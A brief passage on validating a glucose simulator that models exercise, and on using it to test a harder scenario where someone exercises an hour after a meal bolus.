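Even a simulator that models exercise would need evidence that it predicts glucose correctly under the test conditions. Researchers could then also use it to simulate a harder case that the test avoids, in which someone exercises an hour after a meal bolus, when most of the insulin has yet to act.
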